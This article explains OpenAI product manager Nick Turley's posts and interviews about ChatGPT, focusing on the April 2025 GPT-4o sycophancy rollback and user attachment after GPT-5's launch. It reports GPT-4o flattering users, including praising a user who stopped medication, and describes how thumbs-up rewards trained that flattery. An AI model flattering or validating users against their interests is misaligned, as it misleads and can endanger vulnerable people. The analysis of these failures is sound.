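# Nick Turley's posts on X about ChatGPT's product and behavior decisions

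## Who Nick Turley is and what the X account is used for

Nick Turley is a German-born product manager at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He ran ChatGPT until May 2026 and then moved to OpenAI's products for business customers. He posts on X as @nickaturley. While he ran ChatGPT, he used the account to announce product news and growth figures, and to explain and defend changes in how the chatbot behaved. Users had noticed some of these changes before OpenAI mentioned them.

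Turley's posts are one of several sources on the same events, along with OpenAI's reports, his colleagues' posts and his long interviews. Quotations from all of these circulate under similar headings, but they aren't equally authoritative. Posts are short, and Turley chooses what to publish in them. In interviews he answers someone else's questions, and his answers are often cut for length. A company report states OpenAI's official position and usually has room for detail.

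### Career

Turley grew up in Itzehoe, in northern Germany, and studied philosophy and computer science at Brown University, according to OMR's *Nick Turley*, a speaker page for a marketing festival in Hamburg. He then worked in product management at the file-storage company Dropbox and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Humantic AI's *Nick Turley*, a machine-compiled profile whose dates are only a rough guide, lists him at Dropbox from 2017 and at Instacart from March 2020 to July 2022. He joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022. In a podcast interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), Turley said he had asked Joanne, a former Dropbox colleague, to get him off the waiting list for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, and she told him he would have to interview for a job first. He was on the team that released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. He said in the same interview that OpenAI meant it as a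 demo and planned to wind it down after a month.

Accounts differ on when Turley took charge. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 New York Times investigation (also carried by Khaleej Times), Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that he became head of ChatGPT "this year". In TechCrunch's *OpenAI's Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, Zeff (2025) wrote that he joined in 2022 as head of ChatGPT. That can't be literally right, since ChatGPT did not exist when he joined. On his LinkedIn profile, as quoted by OMR, Turley says he has led ChatGPT "from launch".

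Turley most likely led the product work from the start and got the formal title in 2025. OMR's page for a talk on May 7, 2025 calls him "Head of ChatGPT", so if the biography dates from the event, he got the title early that year. The same page calls him "Head of Product for ChatGPT", which suggests that people used these titles loosely. The date matters a little because in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, but Turley was a leader of the product by then, whatever his title.

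Turley also spoke from the product side of the company, so when he explained a model's behavior on X, he was often explaining a model that other people had trained. In a late 2025 profile, The Information described him as one of the key managers responsible for the look and feel of ChatGPT, and reported that admirers credit him with persuading OpenAI's factions of researchers and engineers to agree.

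*Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by Wired, describes OpenAI's reorganization in May 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, officially took over product strategy, having filled in while the executive Fidji Simo was on medical leave. Thibault Sottiaux, who ran the coding agent Codex, took over the central product team, including a planned "super app" that would combine Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Atlas browser. Ashley Alexander, previously in charge of health products, took over consumer products. Turley moved to the enterprise division, so when he posts about the consumer version of ChatGPT after May 2026, he is no longer the person making the decisions about it.

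The move kept Turley in an important part of the business. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) described business adoption as critical to OpenAI on its way to a stock-market listing. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the senior people who had left that summer, including Simo, the former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, but not Turley. His absence from the list is only weak evidence that he was still in the enterprise job in December 2026, and it doesn't show what @nickaturley posted in the autumn. There is little public record of his job or his posts after the summer.

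### The chatbot and the model behind it

Many arguments about Turley's posts depend on the difference between ChatGPT and the model behind it, which people often blur in everyday speech. ChatGPT is a product, an app and a website with accounts, saved conversations, web search and a price list. The replies come from the model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI originally named the product after its model, GPT-3.5, calling it "Chat with GPT-3.5", according to pods.ee's *How ChatGPT accidentally became the fastest-growing product in history*, the episode description for an August 2025 interview with Turley.

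OpenAI has changed the model many times since, but two changes matter most here. The first was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Turley told BG2Pod that its predecessor, GPT-4, had been limited to paying users because OpenAI couldn't serve it to everyone, while GPT-4o was efficient enough to offer for free. The second was GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to Futurism's *What Obsession?*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, then restored it for paying subscribers after an outcry. By November 2026, ChatGPT ran on GPT-6 Astra.

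A model can also change while its name stays the same. Turley told BG2Pod that much of the improvement in ChatGPT comes from iteration too minor for a named release. When a user complains that ChatGPT has become colder or more gushing, the cause may be a new model, a quiet update to the old one, or a change in the app, and the user may not be able to tell which.

ChatGPT answers with the default model unless the user picks another, so replacing the default changes ChatGPT immediately for everyone who never picks a model.

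Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text. It shapes how the model behaves as an assistant and produces most of what people experience as its personality. Turley described post-training to BG2Pod as part of ordinary product work. He said that for web search and personalization, OpenAI's researchers and product staff had to redesign the interface and work out how to post-train the changes into the model.

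Post-training often relies on a reward signal, a score that a person or another program gives to each of the model's answers. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what anyone wanted. OpenAI reported a harmless example in which its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which became noticeable in testing of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. The company traced the habit to rewards it had used to train a "Nerdy" personality. Those rewards happened to favor answers with creature words, and later training spread the habit beyond that personality.

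OpenAI can choose between versions by running an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares what they do. Such a test measures behavior, and people may well come back to something that isn't good for them. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to a model in spring 2025 but lost the argument when A/B testing showed that users kept returning.

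Turley also cares about whether users return, but over a longer period. When the BG2Pod interviewer asked him to divide 100 points among possible measures of success, he gave all 100 to long-term retention. His test was whether enough people come back after three months, which a two-week A/B test can't measure.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Outsiders can compare a post or a model's answer with it. But it describes what OpenAI intends, and a model can fall short of that without anyone at OpenAI having chosen the behavior.

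### A routine post

Some of the posts are routine company news, such as one from August 4, 2025, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). Turley wrote that ChatGPT was "on track to reach 700M weekly active users" that week, up from 500 million at the end of March and four times the number a year earlier. That would be growth of 40% in about four months. The figure was a forecast, since the week had barely begun, and he didn't define an active user in the post.

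Later figures fit the trend. Zeff gave 800 million in October 2025, and the figure in the BG2Pod interview was 900 million in March 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced more than one billion weekly users, though across all its products. There's no particular reason to doubt these figures, but they all came from OpenAI, so the later ones don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

### Four kinds of post

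Turley uses his posts to announce, explain, deny and promise things, and different evidence helps a reader judge whether to believe each kind of post.

Most of Turley's announcements are easy to check. If he writes that a feature is live, people can open ChatGPT and look. Some may not find it yet, but that doesn't refute him, because OpenAI often releases features gradually. Outsiders can't check growth figures the same way because only OpenAI has the logs. A stock-market listing would make them easier to trust, because a company faces legal liability for what it tells investors in a prospectus.

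When a post explains why something happened, outsiders can usually confirm that it happened but have much more trouble confirming the reason. For example, Turley posted a thread in September 2025 about ChatGPT switching models in the middle of a conversation. Screenshots could show the switching, but not OpenAI's reasons for it. Evidence about reasons has to come from inside the company, through a detailed report on what went wrong, internal messages that surface in a lawsuit, or interviews with staff, like the more than 40 current and former employees who spoke to the New York Times. Even that evidence is unlikely to flatly contradict an explanation, because the explanation can be true and still leave out the reason that mattered most.

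When users thought they had found advertisements in ChatGPT, Turley denied it. One good counterexample can refute a denial like this, but almost nothing can fully confirm it. Millions of people seeing no ads would prove little, because a company that runs A/B tests can show a feature to only a small group. A screenshot of an ad wouldn't settle the question either, because screenshots are easy to fake. A case that other users can reproduce, or a record of the test from OpenAI, would be better evidence. The answer also depends on what counts as an ad, and Turley and an annoyed subscriber may both be right by their own definitions.

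Turley's promises can be checked only later, by seeing whether OpenAI did what he said, and only if they included a date and a visible result. A promise to do something "soon" never clearly fails because it sets no deadline. The reorganization complicates this, since Alexander and Sottiaux became responsible for any promise about consumer ChatGPT that was still open in May 2026, though neither had made it.

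### How the posts reach the public

Many readers see these posts second-hand, in a news story or on a blog. Willison's site, for example, has three Turley quotations from August and September 2025, each with its date and time, and these copies will survive if the originals disappear from X. Two are posts. The third comes from a podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky, with bracketed dots where Willison made cuts. A reader skimming the page could take all three for posts, because the credit lines are nearly identical ("Nick Turley, Head of ChatGPT") and only the last few words show whether Turley wrote or said the quotation.

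People who quote Turley's posts also tend to leave out the replies, where users object with their own examples and where Turley might narrow or correct what he wrote. A quoted post is evidence that he published those words at that time, but he may have qualified them minutes later.

Deleted posts are a worse problem because, if nobody copied a post before it was deleted, later readers can't tell whether Turley withdrew a statement or never made it. Finding no post on a subject is therefore weak evidence that he kept quiet about it. The copied posts are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Reporters have more reason to quote an executive during a dispute, so news coverage probably makes the account look more defensive than it is.

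## Sycophancy and the April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people too much. Turley oversaw the update, but the public explanations that week came from the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and a few other colleagues. Turley gave his own explanation months later, in interviews.

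### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Telling someone that their correct proof is correct isn't sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly excludes politeness, warmth, empathy and genuine agreement by themselves, but counts affirmation as sycophantic when it displaces independent judgment or a correction the user needed. By that definition, a reply can be sycophantic without containing a false sentence, for instance if the model carries on as though a bad premise were true.

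*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can agree with a user without praising them, or offer praise while disagreeing ("What a fascinating theory, though the data don't support it"). A test of whether a model gives in to users on factual questions could therefore miss one that gets its facts right but praises every user excessively.

The hard cases involve people who are upset. Suppose a manager humiliates someone in a meeting, and at midnight that person tells ChatGPT they're going to resign by email in the morning. They have no other job and one month's rent in the bank, and they ask it to say they're doing the right thing. "You're so brave, trust your gut" would be sycophantic, even though the user asked for it and would feel better after reading it. A bare list of financial risks would be honest but probably useless. A better reply would take the awful day seriously, decline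 to call the plan a good one, mention the rent, and suggest leaving the email in drafts until the weekend.

A friend might offer only comfort at midnight and bring up the rent at breakfast. ChatGPT can't count on that second conversation, because the user may send the email first. It also knows very little about the user's life. If the manager has been abusive for a year and the user's sister has a spare room, the plan may be fine, and a model that automatically objects has also failed. People will disagree about how strongly the model should object, but it has no grounds to give the reassurance the user wants.

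OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, quotes the instruction that the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that doles out praise. Under the Spec, the assistant may empathize with the reasons for a user's view, but it shouldn't change its stance just to agree.

### The release and the rollback

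OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Altman announced the update on X on April 25, writing that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". The post drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users*.

Users soon began sharing examples, some absurd and others alarming. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) recounts that one user pitched a business selling literal "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius. According to Georgetown Law, ChatGPT told a user who reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

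Altman conceded the point in a reply on X: "yeah it glazes too much, will fix" ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise). On Sunday, April 27, he posted that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. This was a stopgap that the company could apply much faster than it could replace the model.

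The rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman posted that it was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduced his post. Also on Tuesday, OpenAI published its short report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The longer report followed on Friday, May 2.

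Turley has no known posts about the update from those days. Coverage of the episode quotes Altman and two other colleagues. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, wrote in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Turley may have posted something that nobody copied, but the public explanation came from his colleagues.

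### How thumbs-up data could reward flattery

OpenAI explained in its May 2 report that it first trains the model on examples of good answers, then combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals matter because an answer can score well on one and poorly on another.

The April update added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually marks a real failure, but a thumbs-up is more ambiguous because people also press it when an answer merely pleases them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

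An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the honest answer to the user who wants to resign scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The two scores are equal when *w* is one third, and training favors the flattering answer when *w* is higher.

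| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Neither answer changes between the rows, and the primary signal still scores the honest one higher. But at 40%, training makes the flattering answer more likely, here and on every similar prompt.

The same numbers illustrate how OpenAI could have tested each change separately and seen no problem. Suppose the weight on thumbs starts at 20% and two changes each add ten points. Flattery overtakes the honest answer only when both changes are made. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said its changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data had each looked beneficial individually, but may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, worsen sycophancy in some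 cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

McLaughlin's explanation about the system message is compatible with this one, because a bad instruction could have amplified a tendency that training had already produced. Willison suspected a line that told the model to match the user's "vibe", and noted that OpenAI hadn't confirmed removing it. A bad instruction probably wasn't the whole cause, because OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and still replaced the model on Monday.

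It's less clear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have used the data this way, after collecting it for years. But OpenAI's April 29 report describes this feedback as a normal part of how it teaches models. Perhaps OpenAI had used the data in some other form, and the new part was the separate reward signal.

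### What the New York Times added

Six months later, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reprinted in Khaleej Times, described how OpenAI had developed and tested the update. Engineers had made many versions and narrowed them to a handful, which OpenAI then A/B tested. The winner was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

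Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. The team said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language, but OpenAI released it.

OpenAI had already admitted most of this on May 2. It wrote that the A/B tests looked good, that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, that its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and that launching was "the wrong call". The newspaper's main addition on the A/B test is the daily return figure. OpenAI had said only that such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns".

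The accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, and OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy risks in GPT-4o "for a while". But OpenAI's account suggests that testers had a vague unease that was easy to underrate, while the newspaper's suggests that the responsible team had identified the problem and lost the argument.

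According to the investigation, the restored version, a late-March model known as GG, was also sycophantic, though less so than HH. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, which includes at least one before HH, and the New York Times counted GG among them. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG had brought gains in math, science and coding that it wanted to keep. The company called the restored model "more balanced", which is fair as a comparison with HH but doesn't tell users that some of the sycophancy remained.

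*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a deeplearning.ai article, instead says that OpenAI went back to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, the November 2024 version. GG is more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it had restored the "previous" version, and a return to November would have lost the March gains.

### Turley's explanations

Turley first discussed the incident at length on July 1, 2025, in *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), an interview on the company's own OpenAI Podcast. The other guest, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the cause. He said that OpenAI trains the model toward answers that would get more thumbs up, and that a badly balanced signal can make it sycophantic. He also said that only a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem, which he offered as a sign that OpenAI had caught it early.

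It's also worrying, because if most people didn't notice the flattery, or liked it, OpenAI can't expect complaints to expose a subtler version.

The host, Andrew Mayne, asked Turley how OpenAI weighs pleasing people against being useful to them, given that social media companies profit from keeping users online. Turley said OpenAI doesn't optimize for time spent, because a better ChatGPT should take less of a person's time. He said it does care about long-term retention, the measure he also favored on BG2Pod. He added that good incentives don't guarantee good results, and called the sycophancy episode an important lesson.

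In August, Turley gave a fuller answer on Lenny's Podcast. According to Rachitsky's episode page, *Inside ChatGPT*, the interview was recorded the day before GPT-5's launch. Turley said the update had made the model more likely to tell people things that sound good in the moment, such as that they should break up with their boyfriend, and he called this "really dangerous". Asked about the tension between supporting people and indulging them, he described sycophancy as a bug and not a design choice, citing OpenAI's mission and business model as evidence. He said ChatGPT should help a person think through a breakup without making the decision for them.

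That is sensible advice for a breakup, where the user alone knows most of the facts. It works less well for a user who is about to resign with one month's rent saved. A model that only offers a way to think through the decision avoids flattery, but it may also fail to mention that the plan is risky.

The argument from incentives has a bigger gap, because nobody has shown that OpenAI went wrong in April by relying on time spent. Turley is right that maximizing time spent would be a bad goal, but the employees said HH did well partly because people came back to it daily, which the product team did want. Turley's preferred three-month measure wasn't available before the launch, so OpenAI had to rely on short-term evidence of the kind that can favor flattering models.

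He gave a third, brief account in an interview for the New York Times investigation in November. He recalled thinking "We need to solve it frickin' quickly" on the Monday of the rollback, when the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco. They concluded that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This matches the May 2 report but leaves out the other suspected causes it listed.

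### Reactions and promises

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company before the rollback started. He told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted, even though the Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. On May 2 the company conceded much of this, writing that stated goals need strong evaluations behind them. The New York Times reported that some experts were astonished OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was already working on one.

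Willison's opinion of OpenAI's candor improved over the week. He called the April 29 report "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published anything about a personality bug. He was delighted by the May 2 report, which he compared to a good engineering postmortem after an outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the vibe checks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how labs train language models, called the backlash huge but reasonable. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that the episode was much more than a problem of training method.

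OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help in some cases. Someone who quit their job on ChatGPT's encouragement may be much less satisfied once they run short of money. But the remedy only works if the consequences arrive and the person connects them with the advice. A user whom ChatGPT has persuaded that their theory of physics is revolutionary could stay satisfied for years, because people can be content with an adviser who never contradicts them.

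The May 2 promises dealt more directly with launch decisions. OpenAI committed to treating behavior problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. It would also add sycophancy evaluations to its pre-release checks, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

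These checks conflict somewhat with how Turley likes to work. He told Lenny's Podcast that AI teams can't know what to polish until they ship. On the OpenAI Podcast he described model releases as increasingly like software, where a company updates often and pulls back whatever doesn't work. If a tester's hunch can stop an update, some good updates, such as improvements in coding or medical answers, will reach users late. From this point of view the April episode went fairly well, since OpenAI started to fix the problem within three days.

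The comparison with software doesn't hold for advice, however. A rollback can't undo what someone did over the weekend because ChatGPT called it a brilliant idea. Georgetown Law asked whether OpenAI had told the users who received such replies that it now considered the replies a safety concern. Hundreds of millions of people consult the model each week, so a delay of a few days to investigate a specific objection from the team responsible for tone seems worthwhile.

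Outsiders know little about whether OpenAI kept its promise on testing. In late July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. About a week later, Turley said on Lenny's Podcast that OpenAI now measured sycophancy with every release and that GPT-5 was an improvement. He gave no figures there and didn't say whether the test covered praise as well as agreement. The difference matters because much of what users mocked in April was praise. According to *Sycophantic Praise*, researchers had still done relatively little to measure it by 2026.

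Although anyone can run a public sycophancy test on a released model, only OpenAI can show what score would make it hold a model back, or whether it has ever done so. State attorneys general may get some of those records. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a bipartisan coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed the company on June 12, 2026, for documents on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. If the documents include Model Behavior's Slack messages, they could also settle how clearly the team warned about HH before its release.

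## Attachment to a model's personality and the aim of healthy use

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 ChatGPT's new default model and removed GPT-4o, the model it had rolled back in April for flattering people. Thousands of users protested, some writing as if someone had died, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Turley had been telling interviewers that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful, but after the protest he also had to explain why some of them saw it as a friend.

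### Attachment, habit and dependence

A person is attached to a model when they care about that particular one and would feel its removal as a loss, even if the replacement did the same work just as well. Someone who opens ChatGPT every morning out of habit may complain about a new model and forget the old one within a week. A novelist who prefers GPT-4o because it writes good dialogue would happily switch to a model that wrote it better. An attached user might be unhappy to switch even to a better model, because it wouldn't be the one they had talked to during their divorce.

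Attachment doesn't have to be harmful. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber compared it to people's feelings for cars and houses (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026: *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Dependence is harmful when, for example, someone stops seeing friends or can't make an ordinary decision without asking the chatbot.

Attachment to a model and unhealthy dependence on it are hard to tell apart, even for researchers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ChatGPT that scored emotional dependence partly by how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot. An attached user would score higher just for missing the model, even if their life was no worse. The researchers measured problematic use separately, as excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences.

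### GPT-4o's removal and return

Edwards (2025) reports in *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess* that OpenAI removed about nine older models at once. Developers whose software uses the models through OpenAI's API get advance notice of removals, but ChatGPT's consumers got none.

Some of the anger had little to do with personality. In an August 8 post on X, reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said the component that picks a model for each question had broken on launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some users had also lost a model their work depended on. But Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* also quoted a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. In *Communication on the cruelty and present happiness of the return of GPT-4o* (2025), a user on OpenAI's forum reported crying and going without food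 or sleep after GPT-4o was removed. Another forum user, in *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, said OpenAI had assured them in writing in June that GPT-4o would stay available after GPT-5 came out.

Critics of GPT-4o saw the protest as a symptom of the model's problems. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the newsletter writer thezvi said the protesters "wanted their sycophant back" and wished OpenAI had stood its ground, though he also blamed it for giving no warning. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who said he would expect this reaction if OpenAI had made progress against sycophancy and manipulation. That may be right, but people would also have complained if GPT-5 were simply curt. One Reddit user quoted in the same piece agreed that deep emotional bonds with AI are harmful in the long run, but wanted GPT-4o back for creative work and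 didn't see why people were shaming them for it.

In his August 8 post, Altman said that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer it. On August 12 he announced on X that all paying users would have it in their menu by default. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, as VentureBeat reported. Free users didn't get it back. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* compared this to getting people hooked and then charging them. Keeping an old model running costs money, so OpenAI had an ordinary reason to limit it to subscribers, but the free users who missed GPT-4o most now had to pay to get it back.

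### What Turley posted and what he said elsewhere

In his one known X post about the episode, also from August 12, Turley wrote, "We're not always going to get everything on try #1," and added that he was proud of how quickly the team could iterate. TechCrunch quoted the post in *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated*. Turley was writing about the launch in general and made no promise about GPT-4o.

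Turley did make a promise in an interview that day with the journalist Alex Heath, but it was weaker than Altman's "plenty of notice". He said only that if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, it would want to tell people when and how, as it did for developers and business customers. Heath's news story, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, came out first, and the full conversation followed on The Verge's Decoder podcast on August 14.

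In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath asked Turley whether OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to save money. Turley said it hadn't, and that OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler because most people don't want to work out which model suits which question. He said the $200-a-month Pro plan had kept the old models, and the mistake was not realizing how many heavy users were on cheaper plans. This explains why the model menu disappeared better than it explains users' grief over GPT-4o, which Turley treated as a separate surprise. He hadn't expected people to feel so strongly about one model's personality, as opposed to ChatGPT as a whole.

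Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*, took this as proof that the man in charge of ChatGPT didn't understand its users. That is a little harsh, because Turley also said OpenAI had worried for some time about people relying too much on AI. But OpenAI did have a hint about personality, from a study whose lead researcher worked there. In a November 2024 survey of ChatGPT users, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that people were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and that these changes distressed the heaviest users slightly more.

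When Heath read him comments from people who had lost their "only friend", Turley said this wasn't what he had wanted to build. He said it "feels like a side effect" and was worth studying closely. He rejected the simplest precaution, having ChatGPT refuse to give life advice, because some people have nobody else to talk to. His standard was whether staff would unequivocally recommend ChatGPT to a family member who was struggling. He promised to keep working until the answer was yes, but when asked immediately afterward whether ChatGPT had yet to meet that standard, he said he couldn't confidently say so.

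At a press dinner that week, Turley said that GPT-5 was "very to the point", which he liked, but that many people enjoyed having ChatGPT check in with them, according to *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* (Zeff, 2025). He used Robot, a selectable personality that OpenAI had released in preview. An update would make GPT-5 warmer without making it sycophantic. OpenAI's company account announced the change on X, promising small touches such as "Good question" and reporting no rise in sycophancy in internal tests, according to *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* (Tom's Guide). Some users disliked this version too.

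### Does coming back show that ChatGPT helps?

On Decoder, Turley mentioned a recent company post in which he had spent "quite a bit of time" setting out what OpenAI optimizes for. OpenAI published the post, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), on August 4, three days before GPT-5. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and contains the company's main argument about engagement.

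OpenAI reasons that a useful product helps people reach their goals, such as understanding a lab result, and that people go back to what helps them. It concludes that people's daily, weekly or monthly return to ChatGPT shows that it is useful. Like Turley on the OpenAI Podcast, OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion follows only if people seldom return for other reasons, and people also return to slot machines. Turley's preferred three-month measure would filter out some products that please only briefly, but not attachment, which can easily last longer than three months.

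OpenAI had some evidence on this from its joint research with the MIT Media Lab. The November 2024 survey from that research drew 4,076 responses, with 1,743 from very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 2,333 from a random sample of other voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. Users chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, so those with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

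The other part was the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier on average, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The New York Times, in an article reprinted in Khaleej Times, reported that voice mode made no difference. In the paper, however, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users for a given amount of use, but this advantage faded with heavy use.

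The trial doesn't show that longer use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let people choose how long to talk. Someone who becomes lonely in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more. Someone else may lose a job, which leaves them with fewer colleagues and more free time. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened to them afterward. Loneliness and longer use may also increase each other. And since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show how people would have fared without one.

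Even so, the link between loneliness and heavy use makes heavy use a weaker sign of value, whichever causes the other. If lonely people simply talk to ChatGPT more, a rise in use could mean that more people are lonely, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT was bad for them. Similarly, people in hospital are sicker than people outside, and most of them are right to be there. To find out whether heavy use helps or harms people, researchers would have to randomly assign some of them to use ChatGPT less and see how they did.

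The trial is an even weaker test of the return rate, the share of users who come back within a day or a week. The researchers had told all participants to use ChatGPT daily, so participants differed mainly in how long they used it, which OpenAI had already said it didn't want to maximize. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. The New York Times had found people in crisis who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day, far longer than anyone in the trial averaged.

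### Estimates of harm and the "Code Orange"

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analyzed a sample of conversations. According to Khaleej Times, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though the two groups may overlap.

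These are estimates of signs in conversations, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness. They also describe users after GPT-4o was no longer the default, so they can't show how common such signs were in the spring. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies have suggested that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI counted those who showed signs.

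Evidence also suggested that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT lab found that it did much better in simulated mental health crises but still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

In October, Turley told all OpenAI employees in an internal Slack message that this safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The message became public only because four employees described it to the New York Times.

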